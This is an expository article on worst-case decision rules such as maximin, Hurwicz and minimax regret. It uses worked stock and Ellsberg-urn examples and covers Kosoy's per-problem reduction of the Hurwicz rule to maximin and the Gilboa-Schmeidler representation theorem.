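# Worst-case decision rules and which other rules reduce to them

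## What is a worst-case decision rule?

A worst-case decision rule is a method for choosing among options when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. The chooser scores each option by the worst result it could produce and takes the option with the highest score. Mathematicians and economists developed the main rules of this kind around 1950 for problems in which nobody can assign reliable probabilities to what will happen. Several rules that look much less cautious agree with a worst-case rule once the chooser changes the list of possibilities that count. The agreement is complete in some cases and limited to a single choice in others.

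### States, actions and utility

Decision theorists describe a choice with a table. Each column is a state, one way the world might be, and exactly one state is true. Each row is an action the chooser could take, and the full set of rows is the menu. Each cell holds a utility, a number measuring how much the chooser values the result of that action in that state. An action can be as small as buying a share or as large as a policy for every future circumstance, but the theory uses only its row of utilities.

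Denœux's *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2019) describes an investor who must pick one of five stocks without knowing which of three economic scenarios will occur. The fifth stock pays 35, 20 and 23 in the three scenarios. It never pays more than the first stock, f1, and sometimes pays less, so Denœux eliminates it, leaving four.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
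| f1 | 37 | 25 | 23 |
| f2 | 49 | 70 | 2 |
| f3 | 4 | 96 | 1 |
| f4 | 22 | 76 | 25 |

If the investor had a probability for each scenario, the standard advice would be to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying each utility by the probability of its scenario, adding up the row, and buying the stock with the highest total. With a probability of one third on each scenario, f4 has an expected utility of (22 + 76 + 25)/3 = 41, just ahead of f2 at 40.3. A single probability distribution held before any further evidence comes in is called a prior. The rules below are for an investor who has no prior.

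### Maximin over outcomes and over expected utilities

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, the simplest worst-case rule. The investor finds the lowest payoff in each row and buys the stock whose lowest payoff is highest. The minima are 23, 2, 1 and 22, so the investor buys f1. This choice guarantees one unit more than f4 but forgoes 51 units in scenario 2, which helps explain why critics call the rule too pessimistic.

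Complete ignorance is rare, though. People often know something about the odds without knowing the odds themselves, and a probability set (or credal set), written Θ, records knowledge of that kind. It contains every probability distribution over the states that the chooser does not rule out. Each distribution in it is a hypothesis, and the chooser does not weigh the hypotheses against one another. Economists call this predicament Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where numerical probabilities apply, from uncertainty, where they do not. With a probability set in hand, maximin becomes a rule about expected utilities:

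choose the action a with the highest value of min over μ in Θ of E_μ[U(a)],

where E_μ[U(a)] is the expected utility of a under the distribution μ. By convention Θ is closed and convex. Closed means that it includes its own boundary, so that a lowest value exists. Convex means that if two distributions belong to it, so does every weighted average of them. Convexity costs nothing here: expected utility under an average of two distributions is the same average of the two expected utilities, and so it cannot fall below both.

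Wald's rule over outcomes is the special case in which Θ contains every possible distribution. The expected utility of f4 is then 22p₁ + 76p₂ + 25p₃. This weighted average is never below 22, and it equals 22 when scenario 1 has probability one. The minimum over all distributions is therefore f4's worst outcome, and the same reasoning works for any row of any finite table. If Θ contains just one distribution, there is nothing to minimise over, and maximin is ordinary expected utility maximisation.

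Most of the interesting cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the investor is sure that scenario 2 has a probability of at least 0.2 and knows nothing else. The worst hypothesis for each stock puts 0.2 on scenario 2 and 0.8 on whichever remaining scenario is worse for that stock. The expected value is then 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 76 = 32.8 for f4, 0.8 × 23 + 0.2 × 25 = 23.4 for f1, 20 for f3 and 15.6 for f2. The maximin investor now buys f4 because the list of hypotheses has changed, even though the investor is as cautious as before.

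The term "worst-case rule" covers maximin and its variants with offsets. An offset is a constant that the chooser adds to or subtracts from the expected utility under a particular hypothesis before taking the minimum.

### Maximax, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret

Maximax is the opposite of maximin. Under it, the investor compares the highest number in each row and buys f3, which has the largest, 96.

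The Hurwicz rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed, lies in between. It scores an action by

t · min over μ in Θ of E_μ[U(a)] + (1 − t) · max over μ in Θ of E_μ[U(a)],

with t between 0 and 1. The number t is the weight on the worst case, so t = 1 gives maximin and t = 0 gives maximax. (Denœux calls it the pessimism index. Hurwicz himself attached the weight to the best case, and readers who move between sources need to check which way round it goes.) If Θ contains every distribution, the minimum and maximum are again just the lowest and highest numbers in the row. At t = ½ the investor buys f4, whose score of (22 + 76)/2 = 49 narrowly beats the 48.5 of f3. The choice moves with t. Below about 0.49 the investor buys f3, from there up to 0.975 f4, and only above 0.975 does f1 win, so on this table even a quite gloomy Hurwicz investor parts company with maximin.

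Minimax regret works by comparison. The regret of an action under a hypothesis is its shortfall from the best action on the menu under that same hypothesis:

max over b of E_μ[U(b)] − E_μ[U(a)].

The chooser finds each action's largest regret over all hypotheses in Θ and takes the action for which it is smallest. If every distribution is allowed, the chooser needs to check only the individual scenarios, because an action's regret under a mixture of scenarios never exceeds the average of its regrets in each, weighted the same way. The best available utilities in the three scenarios are 49, 96 and 25. f2 falls short of these by 0, 26 and 23, so its largest regret is 26. f4 falls short by 27, 20 and 0, so its largest regret is 27, and the rule chooses f2. Chu and Halpern's *Great Expectations. Part II* explains regret in terms of switching. A person who holds f2 and could switch after learning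 the true state would gain at most 26. Because regret is measured against the best available action, adding an action that nobody would choose can change the choice.

| Rule | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: worst utility | 23 | 2 | 1 | 22 | f1 |
| Maximax: best utility | 37 | 70 | 96 | 76 | f3 |
| Hurwicz, t = ½ | 30 | 36 | 48.5 | 49 | f4 |
| Minimax regret: largest regret (lowest wins) | 71 | 26 | 45 | 27 | f2 |
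| Equal probabilities: expected utility | 28.3 | 40.3 | 33.7 | 41 | f4 |

### Why give up a single prior?

Each stock is now somebody's best choice, so an investor might go back to probabilities and, if nothing favours one scenario over another, give them all the same weight. The best stock then depends on how the states are divided. Denœux splits scenario 1 in two, according to whether there is life on Mars. No payoff changes, but the table now has four columns of equal weight, and the averages become 30.5, 42.5, 26.25 and 36.25. An investor who uses equal weights therefore switches from f4 to f2.

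A better-known argument starts from what people choose. The economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion the bettor does not know. Someone draws one ball at random, and each bet pays $100 or nothing.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
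| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between I and II, and then between III and IV. Very often they chose I and IV. No prior fits both choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more probable than black. Preferring IV to III implies that "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow" and, since yellow is in both, that black is more probable than red. The choices also violate what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, which says that if two actions pay the same in some state, the size of that common payment should not affect the choice between them. I and II pay the same on yellow, as do III and IV, and the two pairs differ only in the size of that payment.

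Maximin yields exactly these choices. If $100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, expected utility is the chance of winning. Let Θ contain every distribution that gives red 1/3, black some λ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remainder. The worst hypothesis for bet II is that the urn holds no black balls, which gives it an expected utility of 0, compared with 1/3 for bet I. The worst hypothesis for bet III is that there are no yellow balls, which gives it 1/3, compared with 2/3 for bet IV. So a maximin bettor takes I and IV. No single prior supports both choices, but maximin does because the worst hypothesis differs from bet to bet. The table also shows hedging, which means mixing actions so that a good result of one offsets a bad result of the other. A bet on black alone could have any chance of winning from 0 to 2/3, but adding a bet on yellow makes the chance exactly 2/3, because the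 sixty balls that aren't red are all black or yellow.

Maximin over bare outcomes ties all four bets, because each might pay $100 and each might pay nothing. Comparing the best outcomes as well doesn't break the tie, and Ellsberg pointed out that minimax regret over outcomes also leaves each pair tied. A bettor who uses the rules in this form ignores the only thing known about the mix of colors in the urn, that a third of the balls are red.

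Ellsberg's evidence from the urn was informal, as he said himself, and he called for controlled experiments. He was struck less by people's first answers than by how many kept to them after he had shown them the conflict with the axioms. He reports that Savage, when last tested, was one of these people. The economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, however, followed the axioms, or said they would. Knight had imagined a similar urn and thought that a bettor who didn't know the proportions would have to act as if the chances were equal.

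The answers also don't show that people follow pure maximin. With the full set Θ, a maximin bettor would prefer red to black even if the urn held one red ball and sixty unknown ones, because possibly none of the sixty is black. Ellsberg expected people to switch to black as the number of red balls fell. He thought that considering only the minimum ignores whatever evidence one has, and his own rule used a weighted average of an action's expected utility under a best estimate and its lowest expected utility over the reasonable distributions. A maximin bettor with a narrower probability set would also switch. For example, one who is sure that at least 20 of the sixty balls are black and at least 20 are yellow still chooses I and IV, but prefers black to red once the urn holds fewer than 20 red balls.

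Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, developed the probability-set explanation into a full theory. In it, a person who has too little information to form a single prior considers a set of priors and, because they dislike uncertainty, values each action at its minimum expected utility over that set. They proved that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of conditions exactly when the person ranks actions by minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. Unless the person is indifferent between all actions, the preferences also determine the set uniquely.

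### Where the rules came from

Wald took maximin from game theory, where John von Neumann had used it for a player facing an opponent. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, Wald replaced the opponent with nature. In his 1950 book he recommended the rule for cases where a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. He called it "minimax" because he wrote of minimising the greatest loss, which is equivalent to maximising the lowest utility. Hurwicz set out his rule in February 1951 in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research body. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, he was less interested in the weighted average than in the whole class of rules that look only at the best and worst cases, and he later worked with Kenneth Arrow on conditions that force a chooser to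 use a rule from that class. Savage, better known for the expected utility axioms that Ellsberg's respondents violated, proposed minimax regret. *Taking risks and picking priors* notes that Franco Modigliani had mentioned maximax. Milnor (1951) then compared the competing criteria through their axioms in *Games Against Nature*.

### Two senses of "reduces to"

When someone claims that another rule reduces to maximin, the claim may be modest or very strong.

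The modest claim is a reduction for one problem. For a given menu and utility function, there is a probability set for which maximin picks an action that the other rule also picks. In the stock table, for example, a Hurwicz investor with t = ½ and no information about the scenarios buys f4, and so does a maximin investor who is sure that scenario 2 has a probability of at least 0.2. But the Hurwicz investor ranks the stocks f4, f3, f2, f1, while the maximin investor ranks them f4, f1, f3, f2, so if f4 is no longer for sale, the Hurwicz investor buys f3 and the maximin investor buys f1.

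The strong claim is that a rule has a representation across all problems. This requires one fixed set of probability distributions for which maximin ranks all actions exactly as the rule does, whatever the menu and utilities. Wald's rule over outcomes meets this requirement with the set of all distributions, because the argument about weighted averages holds for any numbers in the row.

Chu and Halpern draw a related distinction between representing a preference relation and representing a decision rule. They treat a rule as a function that takes a person's tastes, and beliefs if it uses them, and returns a ranking of actions. Representing one ranking requires only some inputs that produce it, while representing the rule requires a translation of inputs that gives the right ranking every time. Even the weaker notion requires a whole ranking, whereas a reduction for one problem requires only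 agreement about the top choice. Such agreement is easy to achieve. For example, f4 is also the maximin choice when Θ contains only the equal-probability prior. Someone reducing a single problem can also choose the probability set after seeing the menu and the utilities, but a representation across all problems requires choosing the set before seeing either.

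## How can the Hurwicz rule be turned into maximin?

The Hurwicz rule ranks actions by both their best and worst cases, while maximin uses only the worst. But in any single decision problem, a maximin chooser with a suitably smaller probability set will pick an action that the Hurwicz rule also picks. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in comments on an internet forum. These weren't peer reviewed, but the argument is short enough to check line by line.

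### Where the argument comes from

Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from a weakness of ordinary Bayesian learning, whose standard guarantees assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment perfectly. An agent acting in the real world can't have such a hypothesis, because the world contains the agent and is more complex than it. The agent might still learn that the environment has some simple property, for example that every other bit in a sequence is 0, while knowing nothing about the other bits. The set of all distributions with that property represents this partial knowledge.

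The agent chooses a policy by imagining an adversary, called Murphy, who picks the worst environment in the set. The agent's score is only a guaranteed minimum, and it will do better than that if there is no adversary.

Murphy has a second use in the theory, and a question about it prompted Kosoy's claim. In some decision problems, a predictor has worked out the agent's policy in advance. Diffractor and Kosoy represent such a problem with a set of environments, each with a different fixed prediction. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it reaches "Nirvana", a state of high or infinite reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly and so avoids any environment with a wrong prediction, and the agent plans as if the predictor were always right. A reader asked whether this trick would fail if the agent did anything with its Knightian uncertainty other than assume the worst. Kosoy replied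 that some other rules reduce to the worst-case rule. Another reply noted that a best-case reasoner could use the opposite trick and imagine going to hell after a wrong prediction.

The reader's worry was reasonable, because if Nirvana has infinite utility, a Hurwicz agent that puts any weight on the best case gives an infinite score to every policy that some environment in the set mispredicts. All policies then tie. Kosoy's argument doesn't remove this difficulty and is useful only when utilities are finite.

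She gave the argument in her shortform, a thread of brief posts, where she asked what would happen if infra-Bayesianism replaced maximin with a different rule. She called the weighted average of the worst and best cases "t-mism", and a reader told her that it was the Hurwicz criterion. In another comment she calls the rule "mesomism" and uses t as the weight on the best case, so the warning about Hurwicz's notation also applies to hers.

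### The construction

Take one menu, one utility function and a Hurwicz chooser with probability set Θ. Let a* be an action with the highest Hurwicz score on the menu. Let μ* be the distribution in Θ most favourable to a*, meaning the one under which a* has its highest expected utility. Now replace Θ with

Θ_t = tΘ + (1 − t)μ*.

Θ_t is the set of all averages tμ + (1 − t)μ*, where μ is any distribution in Θ. Someone who holds Θ_t thinks that nature draws the state from μ* with probability 1 − t, and otherwise from an unknown distribution in Θ.

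Because Θ is convex, it already contains all of these averages. The new set therefore adds no hypothesis that the Hurwicz chooser had ruled out, and it leaves out some of the hypotheses in Θ.

Suppose there are three states, every distribution is allowed, and t = 0.7. Action f yields 10 in state 1 and 0 in the other two, and action h yields 2 in every state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Maximin over Θ | Hurwicz, t = 0.7 | Maximin over Θ_t |
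|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| h | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Maximin over Θ selects h, because f might yield nothing. The Hurwicz rule gives f a score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 and selects f, so a* is f. The distribution most favourable to f makes state 1 certain. Averaging it with each distribution in turn, with weight 0.3 on the favourable one and 0.7 on the other, produces every distribution that gives state 1 a probability of at least 0.3. The lowest expected utility of f over this new set is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so maximin selects f over h.

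The distributions over three states form a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Θ is the whole triangle. Θ_t is a smaller triangle in the corner for state 1, with sides 70% as long and so 49% of the area. The hypotheses on which f does worst lie outside the smaller triangle, and without them even a complete pessimist is willing to choose f.

### Why it always works

For any action a, write m(a) for its lowest expected utility over Θ and M(a) for its highest. Its Hurwicz score is

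H(a) = t · m(a) + (1 − t) · M(a).

Let W(a) be its maximin score over the new set Θ_t. Each distribution in Θ_t has the form tμ + (1 − t)μ*, and expected utility under an average of distributions is the same average of the expected utilities. The part that comes from μ* is the same for every hypothesis in Θ_t, so only the part that comes from μ can vary, and its lowest value is t · m(a). This gives

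W(a) = t · m(a) + (1 − t) · E_μ*[U(a)].

W(a) and H(a) differ only in the last term. Since μ* belongs to Θ, the expected utility of a under μ* can't exceed M(a), the highest value over the whole of Θ. So W(a) ≤ H(a) for every action. For a* the two scores are equal, because μ* is the distribution that gives a* its highest expected utility. Since a* also has the highest Hurwicz score on the menu, every action a satisfies

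W(a) ≤ H(a) ≤ H(a*) = W(a*).

No action has a higher maximin score over Θ_t than a*, which makes a* a maximin choice.

Other actions might tie with a*. If b is also a maximin choice for Θ_t, then W(b) = W(a*) = H(a*). But H(b) is at least W(b), so H(b) is at least H(a*), the highest Hurwicz score available. Hence b is also Hurwicz-optimal, and a maximin chooser with the set Θ_t will pick a Hurwicz-optimal action however they break ties.

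The proof requires that a best action and a most favourable distribution exist, as they always do when the menu and the set of states are finite and Θ is closed. It also relies on the Hurwicz score being a weighted average, so it doesn't automatically extend to every rule that depends only on the best and worst cases. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, this larger class interested Hurwicz most.

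The formula for W(a) has the same form as Ellsberg's rule for his urn, with μ* in place of the best estimate. But Ellsberg's bettor would base that estimate on evidence about the urn, whereas μ* is the distribution that makes the winning action look best.

The stock table from the previous section shows how closely the two scores can agree. With t = ½ and every distribution allowed, the Hurwicz investor buys f4, which does best in scenario 2, so the construction gives the set of all distributions in which scenario 2 has probability at least ½.

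| Stock | Best scenario | Hurwicz, t = ½ | Maximin over the new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 | 30 | 24 |
| f2 | 2 | 36 | 36 |
| f3 | 2 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| f4 | 2 | 49 | 49 |

The stocks f2, f3 and f4 get the same scores under both rules because all three have their best payoff in scenario 2. Only f1 scores lower with the new set, because its best payoff is in scenario 1 and doesn't raise its score. This doesn't change which stock is chosen, since f1 would have lost anyway. In this example the two rules also rank the stocks in the same order, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

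### Ties that the new set breaks

Every maximin choice for Θ_t is Hurwicz-optimal, but a Hurwicz-optimal action may not be a maximin choice for Θ_t. Suppose we add to the three-state example an action k that pays 10 in state 2 and nothing otherwise. Its Hurwicz score is 3, the same as f's, so both actions are Hurwicz-optimal. If a* is f, Θ_t requires a probability of at least 0.3 on state 1 but allows state 2 to have probability 0. The maximin score of k is then 0, so only f is a maximin choice. If a* is k instead, only k is a maximin choice.

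Kosoy attributes the failure to the arbitrary choice of μ*, which can cause it even after a* is settled. Suppose we replace k with an action g that pays 10 in both state 1 and state 2, and take a* to be g. This action also has a Hurwicz score of 3. Certainty of state 1 and certainty of state 2 are both most favourable distributions for g. If μ* is certainty of state 1, f and g both score 3 over the new set, so both are maximin choices. If μ* is certainty of state 2, f's score drops to 0.

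Comparing W with H gives the general condition. When t is below 1, a Hurwicz-optimal action remains a maximin choice exactly when μ* is among the distributions most favourable to that action. No single distribution is most favourable to both f and k, so no choice of μ* can keep both as maximin choices. In this example, a probability set from outside the construction can keep both. If states 1 and 2 must each have a probability of at least 0.3, f and k both score 3 and h scores 2.

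### From complete pessimism to complete optimism

When t = 1, μ* has no weight and Θ_t = Θ, so the Hurwicz rule is already maximin.

At t = 0, all the weight is on μ*, so the new set contains only μ* and the maximax chooser acts like a Bayesian with that prior. In the three-state example, this Bayesian is certain of state 1 and values f at 10. Maximax, the most optimistic rule, thus becomes maximin over a set whose only prior happens to favor the winning action.

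Between these extremes, a lower t means a smaller set, but the set doesn't always shrink towards the same point. For the four stocks, a Hurwicz investor with t = 0.97 buys f4, and the corresponding maximin investor must believe that scenario 2 has a probability of at least 0.03. A slightly more cautious Hurwicz investor, with t = 0.98, instead buys f1, whose best payoff comes in scenario 1. The corresponding maximin investor must now give scenario 1 a probability of at least 0.02 and may think scenario 2 impossible.

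### What goes into the new set

Writing down Θ_t requires knowing μ*, and finding μ* requires knowing a*, the action the chooser was looking for. So the construction can't save the work of applying the Hurwicz rule.

Maximin can be used to search for the Hurwicz choice, but the search brings optimism back by picking the most favorable set. For each distribution μ′ in Θ, the search forms the set tΘ + (1 − t)μ′ and finds the maximin action for that set, along with its guaranteed value. It then keeps the action with the highest guaranteed value. In the original three-state example, a μ′ that makes state 1 certain leads to f with a value of 3, while certainty of state 2 or state 3 leads to h with a value of 2, and no mixture of the three does better than 3. The search always ends at a Hurwicz-optimal action because the best μ′ for each action is the one that supplies its best case.

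The new set also depends on the utility function. If f yielded its 10 in state 2 instead of state 1, the set would require a probability of at least 0.3 on state 2. The chooser's beliefs would have to change even though they had learned nothing about the states.

Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows that the beliefs maximin needs to match a Hurwicz bettor's choices can depend on the menu. A fairly optimistic Hurwicz bettor with t = 0.3, offered a bet on red or a bet on black, scores red at 1/3 and black at 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.47, and chooses black. To make the same choice, the maximin bettor in Kosoy's construction has to believe that at least 42 of the 60 balls are black. If the choice is instead between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", the Hurwicz bettor scores "red or yellow" at 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 and prefers it to the other bet,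 which scores 2/3. The maximin bettor now has to believe that at least 42 of the 60 are yellow. These two beliefs are incompatible, although the bettor has learned nothing about the urn between the offers, and this makes it hard to claim that one fixed set will work across all menus.

### What Kosoy claimed for the argument

Kosoy concluded that, "to first approximation", a theory built on maximin does not need to treat Hurwicz agents separately, because they are special cases of pessimistic ones. The proof supports this conclusion for one problem at a time. She added that a closer look would have to consider how changing Θ to Θ_t affects an agent's prior.

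One commenter took the argument to show that simplicity priors, which favour hypotheses with short descriptions, resemble Hurwicz-like rules or even justify them, rather than that maximin is fundamental. Kosoy replied that she had not argued for the Hurwicz rule, only that someone who already accepts it can reduce it to maximin. She thought the reduction "cheap" for a simplicity prior, since it produces another simplicity prior.

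The proof supports her view on justification. It starts with an action that the Hurwicz rule has already selected, and it works for every t from 0 to 1, so it gives no reason to prefer maximax, maximin or any value in between. To explain why anyone would adopt the Hurwicz rule, Kosoy offered only the modest point that its users can't be accused of a bias towards pessimism.

She also suggested that the reduction might extend to agents that decide using what she calls an ambidistribution, which she describes as a fairly general way of deciding that assumes little. She believed that a similar argument would reduce these decisions to maximin, but she gave no proof in the exchange.

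The argument carries over to at least one broader family of rules. A rule in this family starts with a collection of probability sets, finds an action's lowest expected utility over each set, and scores the action by the highest of these minima. The Hurwicz rule has this form, with the sets tΘ + (1 − t)μ′ from the search above as its collection. Let a* be the winning action, and pick the set that gives a* its score. Any other action's minimum over that set is at most its own score under the full rule, which is at most the score of a*. So a* is a maximin choice for that set, though as before, picking the set requires knowing the winner in advance.

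## Which rules are worst-case rules in every decision problem?

Kosoy's construction produces a new probability set for each menu, but a representation across all decision problems must use the same set for every menu. *Maxmin expected utility*, the 1989 journal version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, identifies the rankings for which such a set exists. The Hurwicz rule usually isn't among them, though it fails only one of the theorem's conditions.

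### Six conditions on a ranking

The conditions refer to mixtures of actions. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's setting, an action yields a lottery with known odds in each state, so a person can mix two actions by tossing a coin to choose between their results. The mixture's utility in each state is the average of the two actions' utilities in that state, so an equal mixture of (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives (5, 5).

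Four of the conditions are routine. The person can compare any two actions, and the comparisons are transitive. If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mix of f and h is better than g and some other mix of them is worse than g. An action that does at least as well as another in every state is at least as good overall. The person prefers at least one action to another.

Certainty independence was a new axiom about constant actions, which yield the same result in every state. It requires that f is better than g exactly when a mix of f with a constant action is better than the same mix of g with that action. The classical independence axiom requires this for mixing with any third action, and a person who accepts it, along with the routine conditions, maximises expected utility under a single prior.

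Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows why the classical independence axiom is too strong for a maximin bettor. If the bettor knows nothing more, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0. Mixing each bet half and half with a bet on yellow reverses their order. The red and yellow mix guarantees only 1/6, because there may be no yellow balls, but the black and yellow mix is worth exactly 1/3 whatever the proportions. The order reverses because a bet on yellow hedges a bet on black but not a bet on red. A constant action does not hedge any bet, so mixing with it should not change the order.

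Uncertainty aversion is a preference for hedging. If a person finds f and g equally good, they find any mix of the two at least as good as either.

These conditions are equivalent to maximin over a closed, convex set of probabilities, by the theorem in the first section. The condition against total indifference is needed only to make that set unique.

Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000), in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, proved a version of the result without coin tosses, in which actions yield plain prizes such as sums of money. They measured utility through trade-offs. If moving from one prize to the next on one event always compensates for the same fixed loss on another, the prizes are equally spaced in utility, so one can average utilities without tossing a coin. They described uncertainty aversion as a preference for smoothing utility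 across states, and they too found a unique set of probabilities.

### From a score to a probability set

The same theorem can be put as a test on scores. Let V(a) be the score of action a, scaled so that an action yielding c in every state scores c. Maximin over a fixed set always produces a score with four properties:

- Monotone: if a yields at least as much as b in every state, V(a) ≥ V(b).
- Constant-additive: adding c to the utility in every state adds c to the score.
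- Positively homogeneous: multiplying every utility by k ≥ 0 multiplies the score by k.
- Concave: a mix of two actions scores at least the same average of their scores.

Conversely, any score with these properties comes from maximin. Certainty independence gives the second and third properties, and uncertainty aversion gives concavity. Uncertainty aversion applies only to equally good actions, but adding a constant can make any two actions equally good. If a scores 5 and b scores 3, one can add 2 to b in every state, apply the axiom, and then subtract b's share of the added 2 from the mixture's score.

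With finitely many states, the proof that such a set exists is mostly geometric. The score V forms a surface above the space of all utility rows. Since V is concave, for any action b there is a flat surface L that touches V at b and is nowhere below it, like a board resting on a dome. Homogeneity makes V straight along the ray from zero through b, so L must coincide with V along that ray and pass through zero. L is therefore a weighted sum of the utilities in the different states.

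These weights form a probability distribution. An action that yields 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere scores at least 0 by monotonicity, and L is never below V, so no weight is negative. For an action that yields the same amount c in every state, L is at least c. This holds for both positive and negative c, so the weights must add up to 1. Repeating this for every action gives a collection of distributions. The expected utility of any action a is at least V(a) under every distribution in the collection, and exactly V(a) under the one found at a. So V(a) is the minimum expected utility over the collection, and adding distributions to make the collection closed and convex doesn't change that minimum.

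Gilboa and Schmeidler proved the general case with a separation theorem, which also covers infinitely many states. The step from properties to a set doesn't depend on how the score was derived. For example, *Decision-making under risk* (2023) derives a score from a different list of axioms but ends with the same lemma and the same kind of unique set.

### Where the Hurwicz rule fails

The Hurwicz score is monotone, constant-additive and positively homogeneous, because the lowest and highest expected utilities both are. But the highest expected utility isn't concave, and with three states this is enough to rule out a worst-case representation. Suppose Θ contains every distribution and t = 0.7.

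| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Hurwicz, t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| g | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| h | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half f, half g | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The Hurwicz chooser ranks f and g above h, and h above the mix, which no maximin chooser can do. A maximin chooser ranks f and g above h only if every distribution in its set gives both f and g an expected utility above 2. The mix's expected utility is the average of theirs, so it is also above 2 under every distribution in the set, and the chooser must rank the mix above h.

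The set mentioned in the previous section requires a probability of at least 0.3 on each of the first two states, which keeps both f and its counterpart in state 2 as maximin choices. With that set, the mix scores 5 × 0.6 = 3. If f and g then become unavailable, the maximin chooser takes the mix and the Hurwicz chooser takes h.

The same contradiction arises for any t below 1, not just 0.7. The actions f and g each score 10(1 − t) and the mix scores half as much, so a sure amount can always be chosen between the two scores.

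The Hurwicz chooser can still favor some hedges. Suppose a third action yields 10 in state 3 and nothing otherwise. An equal mix of all three actions yields 3⅓ in every state, so it scores higher than any single action. Mixing only two of them halves the best case and leaves the worst case at 0, because neither pays anything in the remaining state. In *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022) call a mix that removes all uncertainty a complete hedge. They proved that if t ≥ 1 − 1/k, a Hurwicz chooser with any probability set values a complete hedge of k equally good actions at least as highly as the actions themselves. For smaller t, if there are at least k states, this fails for some probability set. At t = 0.7 the guarantee covers complete hedges of two or three actions but not of four.

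People sometimes choose this way. Chandrasekher and colleagues describe experiments with an urn that holds balls of up to ten colours in unknown proportions. Most subjects prefer a 50% chance of $10 to a bet that wins $10 on any of five colours, but many prefer a bet on a single colour to a 10% chance of $10. A Hurwicz bettor with t = 0.7 who allows every distribution has both preferences, since both colour bets score 0.3. A maximin bettor who finds the ten single-colour bets equally good can't prefer one of them to a 10% chance, because an equal mix of all ten is a 10% chance.

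### When there is only one unknown quantity

With two states, a mix of (10, 0) and (0, 10) has a positive payoff in both, and the Hurwicz rule can be a maximin rule.

Let p be the probability of state 1, and let Θ allow any p from a to b. An action that yields x in state 1 and y in state 2 has expected utility y + p(x − y), which moves steadily in one direction as p grows, so its worst and best cases are at the two ends of the interval. If x is the larger payoff, the worst case is p = a, and the Hurwicz score equals the expected utility at

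p = ta + (1 − t)b.

If y is the larger payoff, the ends change places, and the Hurwicz score equals the expected utility at

p = tb + (1 − t)a.

When t is at least ½, the first of these values is no greater than the second, and the two are the ends of a narrower interval. Every action's Hurwicz score, on every menu, is then its lowest expected utility over that interval. For t = 0.7 and no information about p, the narrower interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7. At t = ½ it shrinks to its midpoint, and the chooser is an ordinary Bayesian. When t is below ½, the ends switch order, and the Hurwicz score becomes the highest expected utility over the interval between them. Unless p was known from the start, the chooser then dislikes some hedges, so no set of probabilities makes maximin match the Hurwicz rule.

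The calculation uses only the fact that Θ is a line segment, so it also works with more states if only one quantity is unknown. Ellsberg's urn has three states, but only the number of black balls is unknown. A Hurwicz bettor with t = 0.7 ranks every possible bet on the urn the same way as a maximin bettor who is sure that between 18 and 42 of the sixty balls are black. The bettor with t = 0.3 needed incompatible beliefs for two different menus because t was below one half.

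An observer can't always tell a cautious person from an uncertain one. When there are two states, t = 0.7 with p from 0 to 1 gives the same ranking as t = 0.9 with p from 0.25 to 0.75, or as pure maximin with p from 0.3 to 0.7. Hartmann (2021) regards this non-uniqueness as inherent in the Hurwicz model.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Choquet expected utility drops the requirement that probabilities add up. It uses a capacity v, which gives every event a number from 0, for the impossible event, to 1, for the certain one. An event never gets a smaller number than an event it contains, but v(black or yellow) needn't equal v(black) + v(yellow). An action's score is its lowest utility, which is guaranteed, plus a term for each higher utility level it can yield. Each term is the increase from the previous level times the capacity of the event that the action yields at least the new level.

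A capacity can represent what a bettor knows about Ellsberg's urn by giving each event its lowest possible probability: 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 0 for yellow, 2/3 for "black or yellow", and 1/3 each for "red or black" and "red or yellow". Suppose an action yields 9 on red, 6 on black and 0 on yellow. It yields at least 6 on "red or black" and a further 3 on red, so its score is 0 + 6 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 3. Maximin gives the same score, because under the worst hypothesis there are no black balls and the expected payoff is 9 × 1/3 = 3.

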